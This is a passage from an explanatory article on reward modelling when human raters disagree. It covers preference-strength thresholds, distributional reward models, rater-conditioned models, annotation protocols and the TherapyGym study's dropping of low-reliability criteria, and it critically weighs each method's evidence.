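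On RewardBench, this method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model that did not use preference strength. The average error fell from 3.8 points to 0.5, although part of that may reflect a smaller scale, because the method penalises large thresholds. Its advantage over three simpler ways of using preference strength was less consistent. Its RewardBench average was higher than all three of theirs in only three of six combinations of dataset and language model.

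The method uses the same thresholds for every rater, so it assumes they all mean the same thing by "slightly better", which did not seem to be true of the HelpSteer3 raters.

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. An answer that divides people could have a 50% chance of a 2 and a 50% chance of a 9, instead of a single score in the middle. The paper reports 2.9% to 7.4% higher accuracy than earlier reward models, though the models compared differed in size.

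Higher accuracy doesn't show that a reward model's predicted spread of scores matches the disagreement between raters. Suppose half the raters give one answer a 2 and half give it a 9, while everyone gives another answer a 5. Each answer wins half the time, but two answers with the same broad range of ratings would also split the labels almost evenly. If the labels don't identify the raters, researchers can't tell which case produced them. To test the predicted spread, they could have many people rate the same answers and compare it with the actual ratings.

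### Telling the model who is judging, or by what rule

For dataset C, the obvious remedy is to give the reward model the rater's camp as an input. The model then gives each answer a separate score for each camp, and in a disputed pair, the gap between the two answers' scores is large for both camps but favors opposite answers. This assumes that raters' preferences are stable and that the developer can find out which camp a new user belongs to. The ten people who preferred the same AI answer only 68% of the time after three days would be hard to assign to a camp.

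A written specification can replace the rater's identity. A description of local coding habits raised F1 by 17.6 points on one set of clinical notes, but the experts' stated criteria mostly worsened Lin and colleagues' predictions about business proposals. A specification helps only if it describes how people actually judge and the model can apply it.

Researchers can also give the specification to the raters. Liu and colleagues had the same people check labels under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. The starting model had an average accuracy of 71.0%.

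| What the raters had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4% |
| Also notes on the task, the qualities wanted and how to judge them | 72.1% |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2% |

The notes added 0.7 points, little more than the 0.6-point difference between reward models trained on the three sets before the raters checked them. The full protocol added another 2.1 points. It contained both detailed rules and tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of better information. But raters had to use a search engine to check factual claims, which would help with mistakes that no definition of "better" could prevent.

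### Dropping criteria that raters can't apply consistently

Developers who reward several qualities separately can leave out the ones that raters judge inconsistently. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did this in *TherapyGym* when they trained a small language model to act as a therapist. Two licensed practitioners scored conversations on 11 skills from a standard rating scale. The researchers dropped guided discovery (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.23) and the use of therapy techniques (0.35).

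An AI judge then rewarded the model for the remaining nine skills and penalised unsafe behaviour. The practitioners' average score for those skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 before training to 0.57 afterwards. Huang and colleagues report that the two dropped skills also improved. That may be because good therapists tend to have these skills together, in which case leaving out two of them makes little difference.

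The choice of which skills to drop was partly arbitrary. Both practitioners scored only about 23 of the 116 conversations, and the researchers kept a skill with an alpha of 0.37 while dropping one at 0.35. They compared the result with other training methods, but the main experiments do not include a version that rewards all 11 skills, so they don't show whether dropping skills caused the improvement.

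Dropping the criteria that raters score inconsistently also assumes that those criteria are dispensable. A reliability cut-off of 0.35 would have excluded all eight qualities that the three psychiatrists scored, including correctness and potential harm.
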